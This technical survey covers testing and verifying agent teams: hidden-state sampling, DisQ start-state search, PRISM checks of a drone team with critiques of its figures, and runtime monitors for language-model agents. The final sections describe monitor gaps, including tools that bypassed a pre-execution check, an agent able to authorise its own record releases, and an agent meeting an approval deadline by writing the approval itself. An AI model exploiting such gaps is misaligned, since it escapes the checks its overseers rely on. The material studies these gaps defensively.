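Marzari and Marchesini applied sampling to recurrent policies, whose hidden state summarises what the agent has observed. They fix one state of the environment and estimate the share of hidden states that would lead the network to choose an undesired action there, such as driving into an obstacle. This share, estimated at a single environment state, is different from the probability of failure within k steps.

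Most combinations of numbers never occur as hidden states, so hidden states drawn at random must be filtered. Marzari and Marchesini recorded pairs of environment states and hidden states during training, and used them to train a classifier that recognises which hidden states can occur in a given environment state. Their method draws hidden states uniformly, discards those the classifier rejects, and counts violations among the rest. In the smallest grid, the classifier accepted about 127,000 of a million draws.

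| Task | Without the classifier | With the classifier | Margin at 99% | Slower comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot, 4 × 4 grid | 23.87% | 1.42% | ±1.00 | 1.44%, 223 s |
| One robot, 8 × 8 grid | 21.24% | 13.37% | ±1.05 | 13.01%, 1,051 s |
| One robot, 16 × 16 grid | 4.94% | 0.79% | ±2.61 | over 45 minutes |
| Two robots pushing a box, 10 × 10 | – | 1.18% | ±1.76 | – |
| Two robots pushing a box, 20 × 20 | – | 1.73% | ±2.12 | – |

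All the estimates in the classifier column took under 0.05 seconds. Marzari and Marchesini could also determine exactly which hidden states occur in the smallest grid, so the agreement with 1.44 percent there is good evidence that the classifier works. The comparison in the 8 × 8 grid uses the same classifier, so it cannot reveal the classifier's mistakes. In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so the true share could be zero.

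These percentages weight every possible hidden state equally, but in operation some histories are common and others almost never happen, so a 13 percent share may correspond to a much higher or lower rate of real mistakes. The paper's definitions also do not quite match the table. They divide the violating hidden states by the whole hidden space, whereas the procedure divides them by the states the classifier accepts. For the smallest grid, the definition would give about 0.18 percent instead of 1.42 percent.

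For two robots, Marzari and Marchesini define a violation as a mistake by at least one robot but report the figure for the worst robot, 1.18 percent. If we read this as a probability, the chance that at least one robot makes a mistake is between 1.18 and 2.36 percent.

A tester can estimate the probability of success within k steps without any of these methods, by running the recurrent team from the start and letting its hidden states develop. Such runs produce only real histories, and in the right proportions. The classifier is useful for questions about a particular state that ordinary runs seldom reach.

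### Rare failures and unfamiliar starts

A margin of ±0.01 is too coarse for a failure that happens once in 10,000 runs. Showing that the rate is below that level takes 29,956 runs without a failure. Measuring a rate of one in 10,000 to within half its value would take about 738 million runs by Hoeffding's formula. Accounting for the small variance of rare events reduces this to roughly 150,000, which is still a lot for a slow simulator and infeasible for real robots. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons as an open problem.

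An estimate also holds only for the mix of starting states in the test. Suppose a team misses its deadline on 2 percent of ordinary runs but on 40 percent of those in which two robots start face to face. If 1 percent of the test runs start that way, the measured failure rate is about 2.4 percent. If a new shelf then makes 20 percent of real runs start that way, the rate rises to 9.6 percent with the same policies. The recursion used in exact checking can instead give the probability from each starting state in the model, and a weighted average of these gives the probability for any mix.

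*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) shows how much the choice of starting state can matter by searching for bad ones. Its agents choose actions using Q-values, which are learned estimates of the total reward still to come. Agents that share a reward should have similar estimates, so the method, DisQ, runs simulations only from starting states where the agents' best estimates disagree strongly. It can identify these states without simulating any steps.

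A run counted as a failure if its total reward was in the lowest 5 percent for random starts. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5 percent by construction, whether the team is good or bad, and only differences from that rate are informative. Each method had a budget of 1,000 runs, repeated 25 times. These are some of the failure rates among the runs each method carried out. "Shared network" means that all agents use one network, and "search" is a genetic algorithm that looks for starting positions with low rewards.

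| Task | Random starts | Random starts filtered by DisQ | Search | Search filtered by DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, separate networks | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread, 4 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 7.0% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents, shared network | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
| Knight, wizard and zombies, shared network | 5.2% | 4.6% | 5.7% | 5.2% |

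Choosing starting states to cause trouble can raise the failure rate more than fivefold, but the filter does not always help, and in one row it picks easier starts than random selection would. In the zombie game, the agents' starting positions account for only 0.4 percent of the variation in reward, so the choice of start can make little difference. Such a search is useful for finding faults, but the failure rates it produces should not be reported as the team's failure rate in operation.

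The significance tests for these failure rates can make a difference look more certain than it is. Gross and colleagues pool all the runs and test them as if they were independent, but runs within a repetition share a threshold or a search history. For average rewards, they correctly treat each of the 25 repetitions as one sample. They do correct for multiple comparisons.

A low reward also does not identify a failure of coordination, as they acknowledge, since a single agent may have acted badly. They checked this against observable events. In the speaker-and-listener game, one agent tells the other which landmark to go to. With separate networks, the listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in 99.2 percent of the low-reward runs and 64.4 percent of the others, or about 66 percent of all runs. In the standard version of the game, which has three landmarks, a listener that picked one at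 random would do about as well. The formula "the listener is nearest the right landmark at the end" would have been false in about two-thirds of this team's runs, while the reward threshold marked one run in twenty as a failure.

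## Eighteen properties of a learned drone team, examined one by one

In 2026, researchers trained a team of drones to hunt for targets and copied the drones' neural networks into decision trees. They then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to check eighteen temporal properties of the copies. They report that the team meets sixteen of them, including all five safety properties. The drones send short coded messages similar to those the same researchers had earlier taught simulated search-and-rescue robots to use (Farooq and Iqbal, *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, 2026).

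### From neural networks to a model checker

The drones fly over a 20 by 20 grid and have to capture three stationary targets. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell up, down, left or right. It can see targets up to 2 cells away and send one of 128 message codes to drones within 8 cells. An episode ends when the team has captured all three targets, or after 200 steps. In training, the team earned 10 points per target and another 100 for capturing all three, and it lost 1 point per collision and 0.01 points per step. The main results are for five drones, but the researchers also tested teams of three and seven.

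A decision tree picks an action by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the nearest target is less than 3 cells away. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced a way to train a tree to imitate a neural policy so that existing tools can check it, and *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to teams. However, *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proved that no algorithm can check the safety of tree policies in general, even if the tree controls a very simple system, and that a finite horizon makes the problem PSPACE-complete. The drone study avoids the undecidable case because its grid has finitely many states.

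The trees' actions matched the networks' 97.9 percent of the time. Agreement was only 78.2 percent when the trees could split only on the drone's raw observations, and adding features that describe space, communication and the task raised it. The finished trees have 1,800 to 4,200 nodes.

Discrete message codes made the networks easier to copy into trees. Two comparison teams sent lists of real numbers instead and had similar success rates, but their trees agreed with the networks only about 85 and 86 percent of the time. These trees met 13 and 14 of the 18 properties, and some of the extra failures may come from poor copying rather than worse drone behavior.

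A model of the whole team would be too large, so the researchers checked the drones two at a time. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. In each two-drone model, statistics from earlier runs stand in for the behaviour of the other drones, and the union bound combines the results for the pairs. The whole check took 18 minutes for three drones, 52 for five and 226 for seven. (The researchers fit these times with the formula 3.8·N^2.9 minutes, but for five drones this gives 404 minutes.)

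### Seventeen formulas without a deadline

Only one of the eighteen formulas has an explicit step bound, the requirement to capture all the targets within 200 steps. The others are checked over the same 200 steps, so "eventually" means F≤200 and "always" means G≤200. The 200-step limit comes from the simulator's cap on episode length.

The 200-step cap makes every "eventually" property harder to satisfy and every "always" property easier. The capture figure is therefore conservative, because a team that succeeds in 97.8 percent of capped episodes would succeed at least as often with unlimited time. The collision figure, however, can underestimate the long-run risk. A probability of 0.3 percent within 200 steps means that about three missions in a thousand contain a collision, but it sets no upper limit on the probability of ever colliding. Episodes also end early when the drones capture everything,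 so a team that finishes in 60 steps has only 60 steps in which to collide.

In PRISM, the bound has to appear in the query or in the model. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, F can take an optional step bound, as in F<=200. The study's collision query, P=? [F collide], has no bound, so it gives the 200-step probability only if the model itself stops after 200 steps.

### The safety properties

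The table gives the results for five drones, with the cap understood in every formula.

| | Formula | Required probability | Result | Agents concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | F collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | Any one pair can cause a violation. |
| S2 | F boundary violation | at most 5% | 2.1% | Presumably any one drone can. |
| S3 | G separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | Every pair must keep its distance. |
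| S4 | F deadlock | at most 2% | 0.8% | This depends on how "deadlock" is defined. |
| S5 | G connected | at least 90% | 94.3% | The whole team must form one network. |

Two drones collide if they are in the same cell at the same step, so neighbouring drones that swap cells do not count as colliding.

The 1 percent limit needs to be justified by the job the drones do. The study's only aviation reference is *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (1983), a US Federal Aviation Administration circular that warns pilots about mid-air collisions and calls for better training and scanning. The 2022 edition mentions drones only as something for pilots to watch for, and its advice doesn't specify an acceptable probability of collision.

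The 94.3 percent reported for S5 is hard to reconcile with the rest of the set-up. The drones reportedly start at uniformly random positions, and messages travel 8 cells. On average, a drone has about 34 percent of the grid within range, so each of the other four is out of range with probability 0.66. All four are out of range with probability at least 0.66^4, or 19 percent. The true figure is higher because drones near the edge reach fewer cells. A team with a drone out of everyone's range is not connected, so at most 81 percent of runs can be connected from step 0 onwards.

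S3 raises a similar problem. Its minimum distance must be more than one cell, since otherwise only a collision could violate it and the result would be 99.7 percent. Two drones that start in neighbouring cells therefore violate S3 at once. With five drones placed at random in different cells, this happens in about 9 percent of starts, so at most about 91 percent of runs can satisfy the property. The simulator may reject such starts, which would explain the result for S3 but make the figure for S5 even less likely. Or the check may ignore the starting state, in which case "always" does not include it.

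### The liveness properties

| | Formula | Required probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | F (at least 1 target captured) | at least 95% | 97.8% |
| L2 | F (at least 2 captured) | at least 90% | met |
| L3 | F (at least 3 captured) | at least 70% | met |
| L4 | F≤200 (all captured) | at least 50% | 43.8%, not met |
| L5 | F progress | at least 99% | met |
| L6 | F terminal | 100% | met |

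The numbers in the first three formulas count targets, not drones. As written, they do not require more than one drone to take part.

L3 and L4 contradict each other. There are only three targets, so "at least 3 captured" and "all captured" are the same event, and both formulas cover the same 200 steps. If that event has a probability of 43.8 percent, L3 misses its 70 percent threshold, and the team meets at most fifteen of the eighteen properties. L3 could hold if the checker had evaluated it without the 200-step limit, but the study rules this out.

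The reported training success rate of 73.8 percent raises the same question. Under the reward, a mission succeeds when the team captures all three targets. When the researchers simulated the same networks, the team captured all three in only 48.2 percent of episodes. Both figures can be right only if "success" has a weaker meaning in the training figure.

If "terminal" means that the episode has ended, L6 does not test the drones, because the simulator ends every episode by step 200. Even a team that never moved would satisfy L6 with probability 1.

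The researchers call the failure of L4 a performance limitation rather than a safety concern. The failure does not seem to come from an impossible deadline. A single drone flying along every fifth row passes within 2 cells of every point on the grid, and this takes at most 107 moves from any starting cell. Short detours to the targets add at most 12 moves in total. If one drone is enough for a capture, it could finish in under 120 steps with a fixed flight plan, whereas the trained team of five usually takes more than 200.

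### The cooperation properties

| | Formula | Required probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | G (sent → F received) | at least 80% | met |
| C2 | G (received → F action changes) | at least 70% | met |
| C3 | F (found → F team aware) | at least 85% | met |
| C4 | F simultaneous approach | at least 60% | met |
| C5 | F coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% |
| C6 | F roles differ | at least 75% | 68.8%, not met |
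| C7 | G (efforts differ by at most ε) | at least 80% | met |

The first three formulas put one temporal operator directly inside another. The study calls all eighteen formulas PCTL, but PCTL requires a probability operator between the two temporal operators. PRISM can still check such formulas as LTL-style properties.

In C1 and C2, the cap gives late messages less time than early ones to affect a drone's actions. A message received at step 10 has 190 steps left, but one received at step 199 has almost none. C2 also accepts any change of action, whether or not the message caused it, so a drone that was going to turn a corner anyway satisfies C2.

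C6 holds if, at some step, one drone is more than twice as far from its target as another drone is from its own. Two drones at 3 and 7 cells from their targets satisfy it, whatever the other three are doing. This measures how unevenly the drones are spread, which is only a rough sign of different roles. The researchers attribute the failure to the lack of any explicit role in the features, and suggest telling each drone which target is its own, which would require retraining.

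C7 applies to every pair at every step. A drone's effort is the number of steps on which it moved, divided by the total number of steps. If the total means steps so far, a drone that moves at the first step has an effort of 1 and one that does not move has an effort of 0, so the pair violates the property immediately for any ε below 1. If the total means the full 200 steps, the difference after the first step is 0.005. The verdict could depend on which definition the model uses.

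### Is "team aware" trivially true?

When drone i discovers a target, the study defines the team as aware if some other drone j sends the code m_found within 10 steps of the discovery. Despite the name, this property is existential, so in a team of five, only one teammate has to send the code and the other three may have no information about the target.

C3 then puts this condition in an implication under "eventually":

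F (found → F team aware).

A formula of this shape is true whenever the "if" part is false for at least one step. How often that happens here depends on what "found" means.

If "found" is true only at the moment of a discovery, C3 is trivially true on any run with more than 15 joint states, even if no drone ever sends a message. Five drones can make at most 15 first sightings of three targets, so a run that long must include a step without a discovery, which is enough to make C3 true.

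If "found" stays true after the first discovery, C3 can fail only when a drone has a target in sight at step 0. At most 13 cells lie within a straight-line distance of 2 from a target. With five drones, three targets and 400 cells, the chance that some drone starts in sight of some target is at most 5 × 3 × 13/400, or 49 percent. At least 51 percent of runs therefore satisfy C3 without any communication, and the others satisfy it if a teammate sends the right code in time. Under either definition, meeting the 85 percent threshold is weak evidence that the drones communicate about targets.

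A formula closer to the intended meaning is

∀i G (found_i → F≤10 ∃j≠i signal_j),

where found_i marks a discovery by drone i and signal_j means that drone j is sending m_found. To require a signal from every teammate, each at its own time, ∀j≠i would have to stand in front of F≤10. In either version, a discovery after step 190 has a window that extends past the cap, so some runs will end without a verdict.

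The code is also uncertain evidence. A teammate may send m_found because it has spotted a different target, not because it has heard about the first one. More than one code may also signal a discovery. Farooq and Iqbal's earlier system had only 16 codes, and by clustering they found that four of them mainly meant "target discovery". If the 128 codes in the drone study divide similarly, a property that checks for a single code will miss many real announcements.

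### Simulating the original networks

All the PRISM results describe the trees. To test whether they also hold for the original networks, the researchers ran those networks for 10,000 episodes and measured six of the properties directly.

| Property | Trees | Networks | Difference in points | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| S2, boundary violation | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
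| S3, separation | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| L1, at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| L4, all targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| C5, coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

Every difference in the table is larger than its margin, though only just for collisions, so the trees and the networks behave differently. This contradicts the researchers' statement that the differences for the safety properties all lie within the confidence intervals. The networks do better than the trees on all six properties. L4 still fails, since even the upper end of its interval is below 50 percent.

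For these six properties, the simulation is stronger evidence about the networks than the PRISM check, because it involves the whole team and needs neither the trees nor the pairwise models. About 20 of the 10,000 episodes contained a collision, and this alone puts the rate well below 1 percent for starts like those in the simulation. The trees are more useful for explaining why a collision happens. An engineer can trace the questions that lead to a dangerous action, and the researchers extract subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes for this purpose.

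### The bound that is supposed to connect trees and networks

The researchers also prove a general limit on how much worse the networks can be. If a tree and its network disagree at a fraction ε of steps, then over H steps

P(bad event with the networks) ≤ P(bad event with the trees) + H·ε.

Given the same random events, a team using the trees and a team using the networks go through the same run until the trees and networks first disagree. By the union bound, the probability of any disagreement within H steps is at most H·ε.

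Here ε is 0.021 and H is 200, so the added term is 4.2, the average number of disagreements in a full-length run. The researchers acknowledge that this term gives no useful limit on a probability, because no probability exceeds 1.

With a collision probability of 0.003 for the trees, the formula gives a limit below 1 only if 0.003 + 0.021·H < 1, so H can be at most 47. Even at 47 steps, the limit on the collision probability is 99 percent. Keeping the limit within 1 percent would require H·ε to be at most 0.007, a third of the current disagreement in a single step. Over 200 steps, the trees would then have to match the networks in 99.9965 percent of decisions.

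The situation is worse if the 97.9 percent refers to one drone's decisions. Five drones could then disagree with their trees at up to 10.5 percent of steps, and the formula would give no information beyond step 9.

The researchers attribute the good match on safety to where the disagreements occur. Only 7 percent are in states where a drone is within 2 cells of another, while 68 percent are in crowded areas with at least three neighbours in communication range. This explanation is plausible, but it does not make the bound useful. Counting only the disagreements close to another drone still adds 0.07 × 4.2, or 29 percentage points. Leaving out the others would also be invalid, because a wrong turn made at a distance can put a drone on a collision course.

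### Adding up the pairs

By the union bound, the team's collision probability is at most the sum of the collision probabilities of its pairs. This holds only if each pair's probability is correct when that pair flies with the full team, but the model estimates the rest of the team's behaviour from recorded runs.

Small errors in the pairwise figures also add up. Suppose each pair's figure is 0.08 percentage points too low. A team of seven has 21 pairs, so the errors total 1.68 points, which exceeds the 1 percent limit even before adding the collision probability itself. With five drones there are 10 pairs, and their errors total 0.8 points, which raises the reported 0.3 percent to 1.1 percent, also over the limit. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, but we can't assume this when guaranteeing that the team meets the limit.

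The method suits S1, S3 and C7, where a violation always involves one particular pair. It does not directly suit connectivity, because two drones far apart may be connected through a third. It also does not directly suit the capture of all targets, because any of the five drones may contribute. For these two properties, the result depends much more on how well the statistics represent the missing drones.

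The pairwise models are also puzzlingly small. The researchers report about 160,000 reachable states and attribute the low number to limits on how drones can move. But two drones on a grid of 400 cells have 160,000 joint positions, and all or nearly all of them are possible starts under random placement. That leaves about one state for each joint position, although the model is also supposed to record messages, velocities and various flags. With so few states, it could not have separate states for the same two drones in the same cells before and after they capture a target.

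### Proposed remedies

The researchers say that they verify an approximation and do not claim provably conservative limits. They name three sources of error: the copying into trees, the model's treatment of leaves that cover several actions, and the estimated behaviour of neighbours. They also warn that the results apply only to a simple grid, a communication range of 8 cells and uniformly random starts, and that teams of more than seven or eight drones would need a different decomposition.

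Their first remedy is to replace estimated probabilities with ranges. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* describes Markov chains in which a transition's probability can be a range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, which is useful when the numbers come from data. PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probability of an event over all values within the ranges. The highest collision probability would be a cautious figure to compare with the limit.

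The researchers expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3 to about 0.8 percent, based on 99 percent confidence intervals with widths of 0.03 to 0.05. They seem to have too few samples for intervals that narrow. The median number of samples behind each estimate is 87, for which the narrowest possible interval of the kind they propose (Clopper–Pearson) is 0.059 wide. This minimum applies only when an action never or always occurred in the sample. For an action chosen about half the time, the width is about 0.28. The resulting collision figure could therefore be well above 0.8 percent, and perhaps above the limit.

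The second remedy is contracts between drones. A contract might require a drone within 3 cells of another to send an "avoid" message with probability at least 0.9. The checker would verify that each drone satisfies the contract, and could then rely on it when checking the others. This would replace some of the statistics about neighbours with a stated assumption, but someone would still have to show that the original networks, and not just the trees, satisfy the contract.

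The researchers planned to publish the code once the paper was accepted and to provide the definitions of all eighteen predicates as supplementary material. With the code and definitions, an outsider could quickly settle most of these discrepancies, starting with L3 and L4, by running both queries on the same model.

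## Watching a live system for missed deadlines, including teams of language-model agents

A runtime monitor reads each joint state as a live system produces it and reports whether the run in progress satisfies a formula. Its verdict covers only that run, but the monitor needs no model of the environment and no access to the agents' networks, so it can watch systems too large or too poorly understood for the methods in earlier sections.

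### Rewriting the formula at each step

A simple monitor rewrites the formula after every step, so that it states only what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. For F≤k p, the rules are:

- If p holds now, the formula becomes "true".
- If p does not hold and k is greater than 0, the formula becomes F≤(k−1) p, which applies from the next step.
- If p does not hold and k is 0, the formula becomes "false".

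For G≤k p, the monitor counts down while p holds. The formula becomes false at the first step where p fails, or true if p still holds when the count reaches 0.

In the earlier dock run, B docks at step 4 and C at step 5. The table shows what remains of a 4-step deadline for each robot.

| After step | B's deadline | C's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | F≤3 dock_B | F≤3 dock_C |
| 1 | F≤2 dock_B | F≤2 dock_C |
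| 2 | F≤1 dock_B | F≤1 dock_C |
| 3 | F≤0 dock_B | F≤0 dock_C |
| 4 | true | false |

The monitor keeps G (request → F≤4 reply) in force and adds a countdown for each unanswered request. If requests arrive at steps 1 and 3 and nobody has replied by the end of step 3, the monitor then tracks the original formula together with F≤1 reply and F≤3 reply.

### Three verdicts

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart defined three verdicts for a run that is still in progress. The verdict is "true" if every continuation satisfies the formula, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "not yet known" otherwise. As in the definition of a safety property, these continuations include ones the real system could not produce. If a robot has 3 steps left to reach a dock 10 cells away, the verdict is still "not yet known", because the monitor has no information about the robot's speed.

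Rewriting sometimes gives a verdict later than this definition would. No run can satisfy "F≤3 dock and G≤3 (not dock)", so the correct verdict is "false" from the start. A monitor that applies only the rules above returns "false" when the robot docks, or at step 3 if it hasn't docked by then. For a bounded formula, the delay cannot exceed the formula's temporal depth.

For a team, the agent quantifier determines how early a monitor can reach a verdict. The last column shows each requirement applied to the earlier dock and guard tables with k = 6.

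| Requirement | Earliest "true" | Earliest "false" | Verdict with k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀i F≤k dock_i | when the last agent docks | step k | true at step 5 |
| ∃i F≤k dock_i | when the first agent docks | step k | true at step 2 |
| ∀i G≤k guard_i | step k | when any agent is off guard | false at step 0 |
| ∃i G≤k guard_i | step k | when every agent has been off guard at least once | false at step 3 |

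Neither docking requirement can fail early, because all the robots could still arrive at step k.

### How much the monitor has to remember

In the example with requests at steps 1 and 3, the monitor held F≤1 reply and F≤3 reply. If one reply answers every pending request, the first countdown implies the second, so the monitor can discard the second. Because the oldest request always expires first, the monitor needs only one countdown, however many requests arrive.

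If each reply answers one particular request, the monitor needs a separate countdown for each request, because a reply to one leaves the others pending. Each countdown lasts at most k steps, so with up to r new requests per step, the monitor never holds more than r·k countdowns. With one request per step and k = 50, the limit is 50. Without a deadline, the list of unanswered requests could grow forever.

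These numbers multiply when agents have separate deadlines. If each of ten agents must answer its own requests, the monitor keeps ten countdowns, or ten lists of countdowns. If the requirement covers every ordered pair of agents, the monitor keeps 90. The formula ∀i F≤k dock_i needs less memory because all the agents share a deadline, so the monitor keeps only one shared countdown, plus a yes-or-no record for each agent.

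### Turning a log into propositions

A language-model agent's run is a log of messages and tool calls, and the monitor must determine which propositions each entry makes true. For each tool call, Elkoussy and Perez record the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the log. Some propositions, such as "the agent searched for this product", follow directly from these fields. Others depend on the state of the surrounding system. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, queries a shop's records to check whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer.

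Propositions about meaning, such as "this message reveals a patient's identity", need a labeller, which may be a language model. Its errors matter more as the window grows. Suppose a labeller wrongly reports a reply at 2 percent of the steps without one, and its errors are independent. Over the 31 steps of F≤30 reply, it has a 47 percent chance of making at least one false report, so the monitor would miss almost half of all missed deadlines. A labeller that misses p at 2 percent of steps would raise a false alarm on 47 percent of the runs that satisfy G≤30 p.

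Two labellers can also disagree about what they are labelling. Elkoussy and Perez asked language-model agents questions about software repositories and tested in two ways whether the agents' tool results supported their answers. One test was a fixed rule that every identifier in the answer must appear in some tool output, and the other was a language-model judge. The rule accepted 20.9 percent of answers and the judge 6.4 percent. They agreed on 77.6 percent, but two independent labellers with those acceptance rates would agree on about 75 percent by chance. For the agreement to be 77.6 percent, only about 2.5 percent of answers can have passed both tests, so most of the answers that the judge accepted broke the rule. The figures therefore do not support Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

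The log must also group facts from the same call into one step, since one call can make several facts true at once, for example by creating a record and opening a channel. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that feeding these facts to a monitor one at a time inflates the step count in every bounded window without producing an error. If each call yields three facts, a reply that came 4 calls after its request appears to have come 12 steps later.

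### Steps in a team without a common clock

Agents that work at their own pace have no common step, so a deadline measured in steps depends on which events are counted. Suppose a planning agent asks a coding agent to reply within 4 steps. If every log entry counts as a step, a third agent can use up all 4 by making four quick tool calls. If only the coding agent's own actions count, it can avoid missing the deadline by doing nothing.

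Clock time avoids both problems, but the monitor must then run checks even when no event arrives, because a silent agent adds nothing to the log. In *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026) explain that rules for debates between agents need deadlines because the wait for a message might otherwise never end. They use language models to write such rules in the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), a language with explicit time points and variables that can stand for agents.

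Messages can also arrive late or out of order. A reply that an agent sent before the deadline may reach the monitor after the deadline. The monitor can wait for a grace period, which delays every alarm, or raise the alarm at once and withdraw it if the reply arrives. RTEC accepts delayed events, but someone still has to decide which behaviour suits the application.

### AgentLTL: rules for one agent's log

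Elkoussy and Perez's language has an explicit step bound. WithinSteps(search, cite, 4) is true if a citation occurs at the first search or within the next 4 calls. Unlike G (search → F≤4 cite), it checks only the first search, so later searches need no citation, and it is false if the agent never searches. The language's quantifiers range over data in the log, such as file names, and not over agents.

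As printed, the evaluation algorithm can give wrong results for ordinary temporal formulas because it checks a basic statement such as "the agent called cite" against the whole log, whichever step it has reached. For example, it would accept a run that cites first and searches afterwards as satisfying G (search → F cite). The benchmark checks order with separate predicates that compare positions, so this problem should not affect its results.

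The benchmark has 12 kinds of task at five levels of difficulty, each requiring 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. The rules cover which tools the agent calls, in what order, how often and with what arguments, but do not include WithinSteps. Seven models each completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

- With no enforcement, the average compliance score was 0.76 out of 1.
- "Block and warn" rejects a call that breaks a rule but lets it through if the agent immediately repeats it unchanged. The average rose to 0.85.
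- "Soft block" ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The average fell slightly, to 0.75.

These averages weight the seven models equally. The last result is probably because ending a run prevents the agent from recovering. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.60 without enforcement, 0.87 with warnings and 0.53 with soft blocks.

A correct answer is weak evidence that the agent followed the procedure. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94 percent of runs but passed only 15 percent of the checks on the overall order of calls. An agent could likewise miss a deadline on an intermediate step without affecting the final answer.

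### Agent-C: checking each call before it runs

In Agent-C, a rule might require the agent to identify the customer before opening an order. When the language model proposes a call, the system adds it to the log and translates the updated log into a logical formula. A solver checks whether the log still complies with the rules. If it doesn't, the system discards the call and asks the model for another. With open-weight models, the system can discard only the offending part of the output and continue from there.

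Kamath and colleagues tested the system on retail and airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools. In the table, "conformance" measures whether agents followed the policy, and "utility" measures how many tasks they completed while following it.

| Model | Conformance alone | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility alone | Utility with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
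| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Conformance is perfect by design, because a call that breaks a rule never runs. This does not show that the formal rules match the shop's written policy.

The main predicates in Agent-C's language are Before, After, Seq, Forall and Exists. None of them takes a step bound, so a rule such as "After opening a file, the agent must close it" has no deadline. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error. It can detect the missing call but cannot guarantee that the model ever makes it. The predicates also range over one agent's calls and arguments, not over agents.

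### First-order rules with time windows

Kekatos and colleagues monitor an agent that arranges medical evacuations. One of their rules permits the release of a casualty's record to a partner only if someone authorised it within a preceding time window. The rule is first-order, meaning it has variables, here for the casualty and the partner, so authorisation to release one casualty's record doesn't cover another's, and nobody has to list the casualties in advance.

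Another rule looks backwards, requiring that whenever an aircraft launches for an urgent casualty, the log contains a report of that casualty from the past 60 minutes. On 18 test runs, the monitoring engine MonPoly found violations at the same six points as the researchers' own monitor. A second engine, DejaVu, received the rules without their time windows and found five of the six. It missed the late launch, where only the elapsed time was wrong.

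The rule catches late launches but not missing ones. If no aircraft ever launches, nothing triggers the rule, and the casualty waits without an alarm. Kekatos and colleagues say their framework cannot express the requirement that a casualty must eventually reach a surgical facility. A bounded version does have a backward-looking form. At every step, if there was a request exactly k steps ago, there must have been a reply between then and now. The monitor has to check this at every clock tick as well as after every event.

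Some conditions cannot be written as a first-order formula. For example, a record must never be able to reach a forbidden server through any chain of open channels. The chain may have any number of links, so no single formula covers networks of every size. A formula could list every possible chain length for a network of at most 10 servers, but Kekatos and colleagues use a graph search because channels open and close during a run.

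### How common bounded and team requirements are

The four approaches differ in whether they can express deadlines and whether they can refer to several agents.

| | Bound | Variables range over | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLTL (Elkoussy and Perez) | Tool calls after the first use of a tool | Data in the log | One agent's finite log, during or after the run |
| Agent-C (Kamath and colleagues) | None in the main predicates | Calls and their arguments | One agent's calls, before they run |
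| Evacuation monitor (Kekatos and colleagues) | Time windows that look backwards | Casualties, partners and other data | One agent's calls, before they take effect |
| RTEC (Kouvaras and colleagues) | Time points | Agents and other data | Streams of events from several agents |

In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies and find that runtime guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They rank safety over whole plans among the most important open problems. They classify the studies by stage of work, time of checking and formal basis, but do not separate bounded requirements from unbounded ones, or teams from single agents, so it is difficult to say how common bounded or multi-agent requirements are in the wider literature. Elkoussy and Perez identify timing and coordination between agents as gaps in their benchmark's rules.

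Writing the rules correctly is another obstacle. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, only 25 to 34 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A monitor that checks a mistranslated deadline may report "true" on every run that misses the real one.

### Detecting a missed deadline and preventing one

A monitor detects a violation of F≤4 reply at step 4, when it is too late to prevent it. When a requirement forbids something, checking each action before it takes effect can be enough to prevent a violation. Kekatos and colleagues apply every proposed call to a copy of their world model and execute the call only if the result complies.

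They tested this in 400 simulated evacuations with a simple planner that had no information about the rules. Without the check, the planner reached a forbidden state in 77 percent of evacuations and delivered the casualty's record in all of them. With the check, it never reached a forbidden state, but deliveries fell to 85 percent. After a refusal, it found a permitted alternative about four times in five.

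These results depend on the check covering every route to the forbidden outcome. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that could place a record on a forbidden server without triggering the check, and that the agent could authorise its own releases. They fixed both faults before producing their reported results. An agent that must obtain approval within 4 steps could similarly meet its deadline by writing the approval itself, so the log has to record who performed each action.

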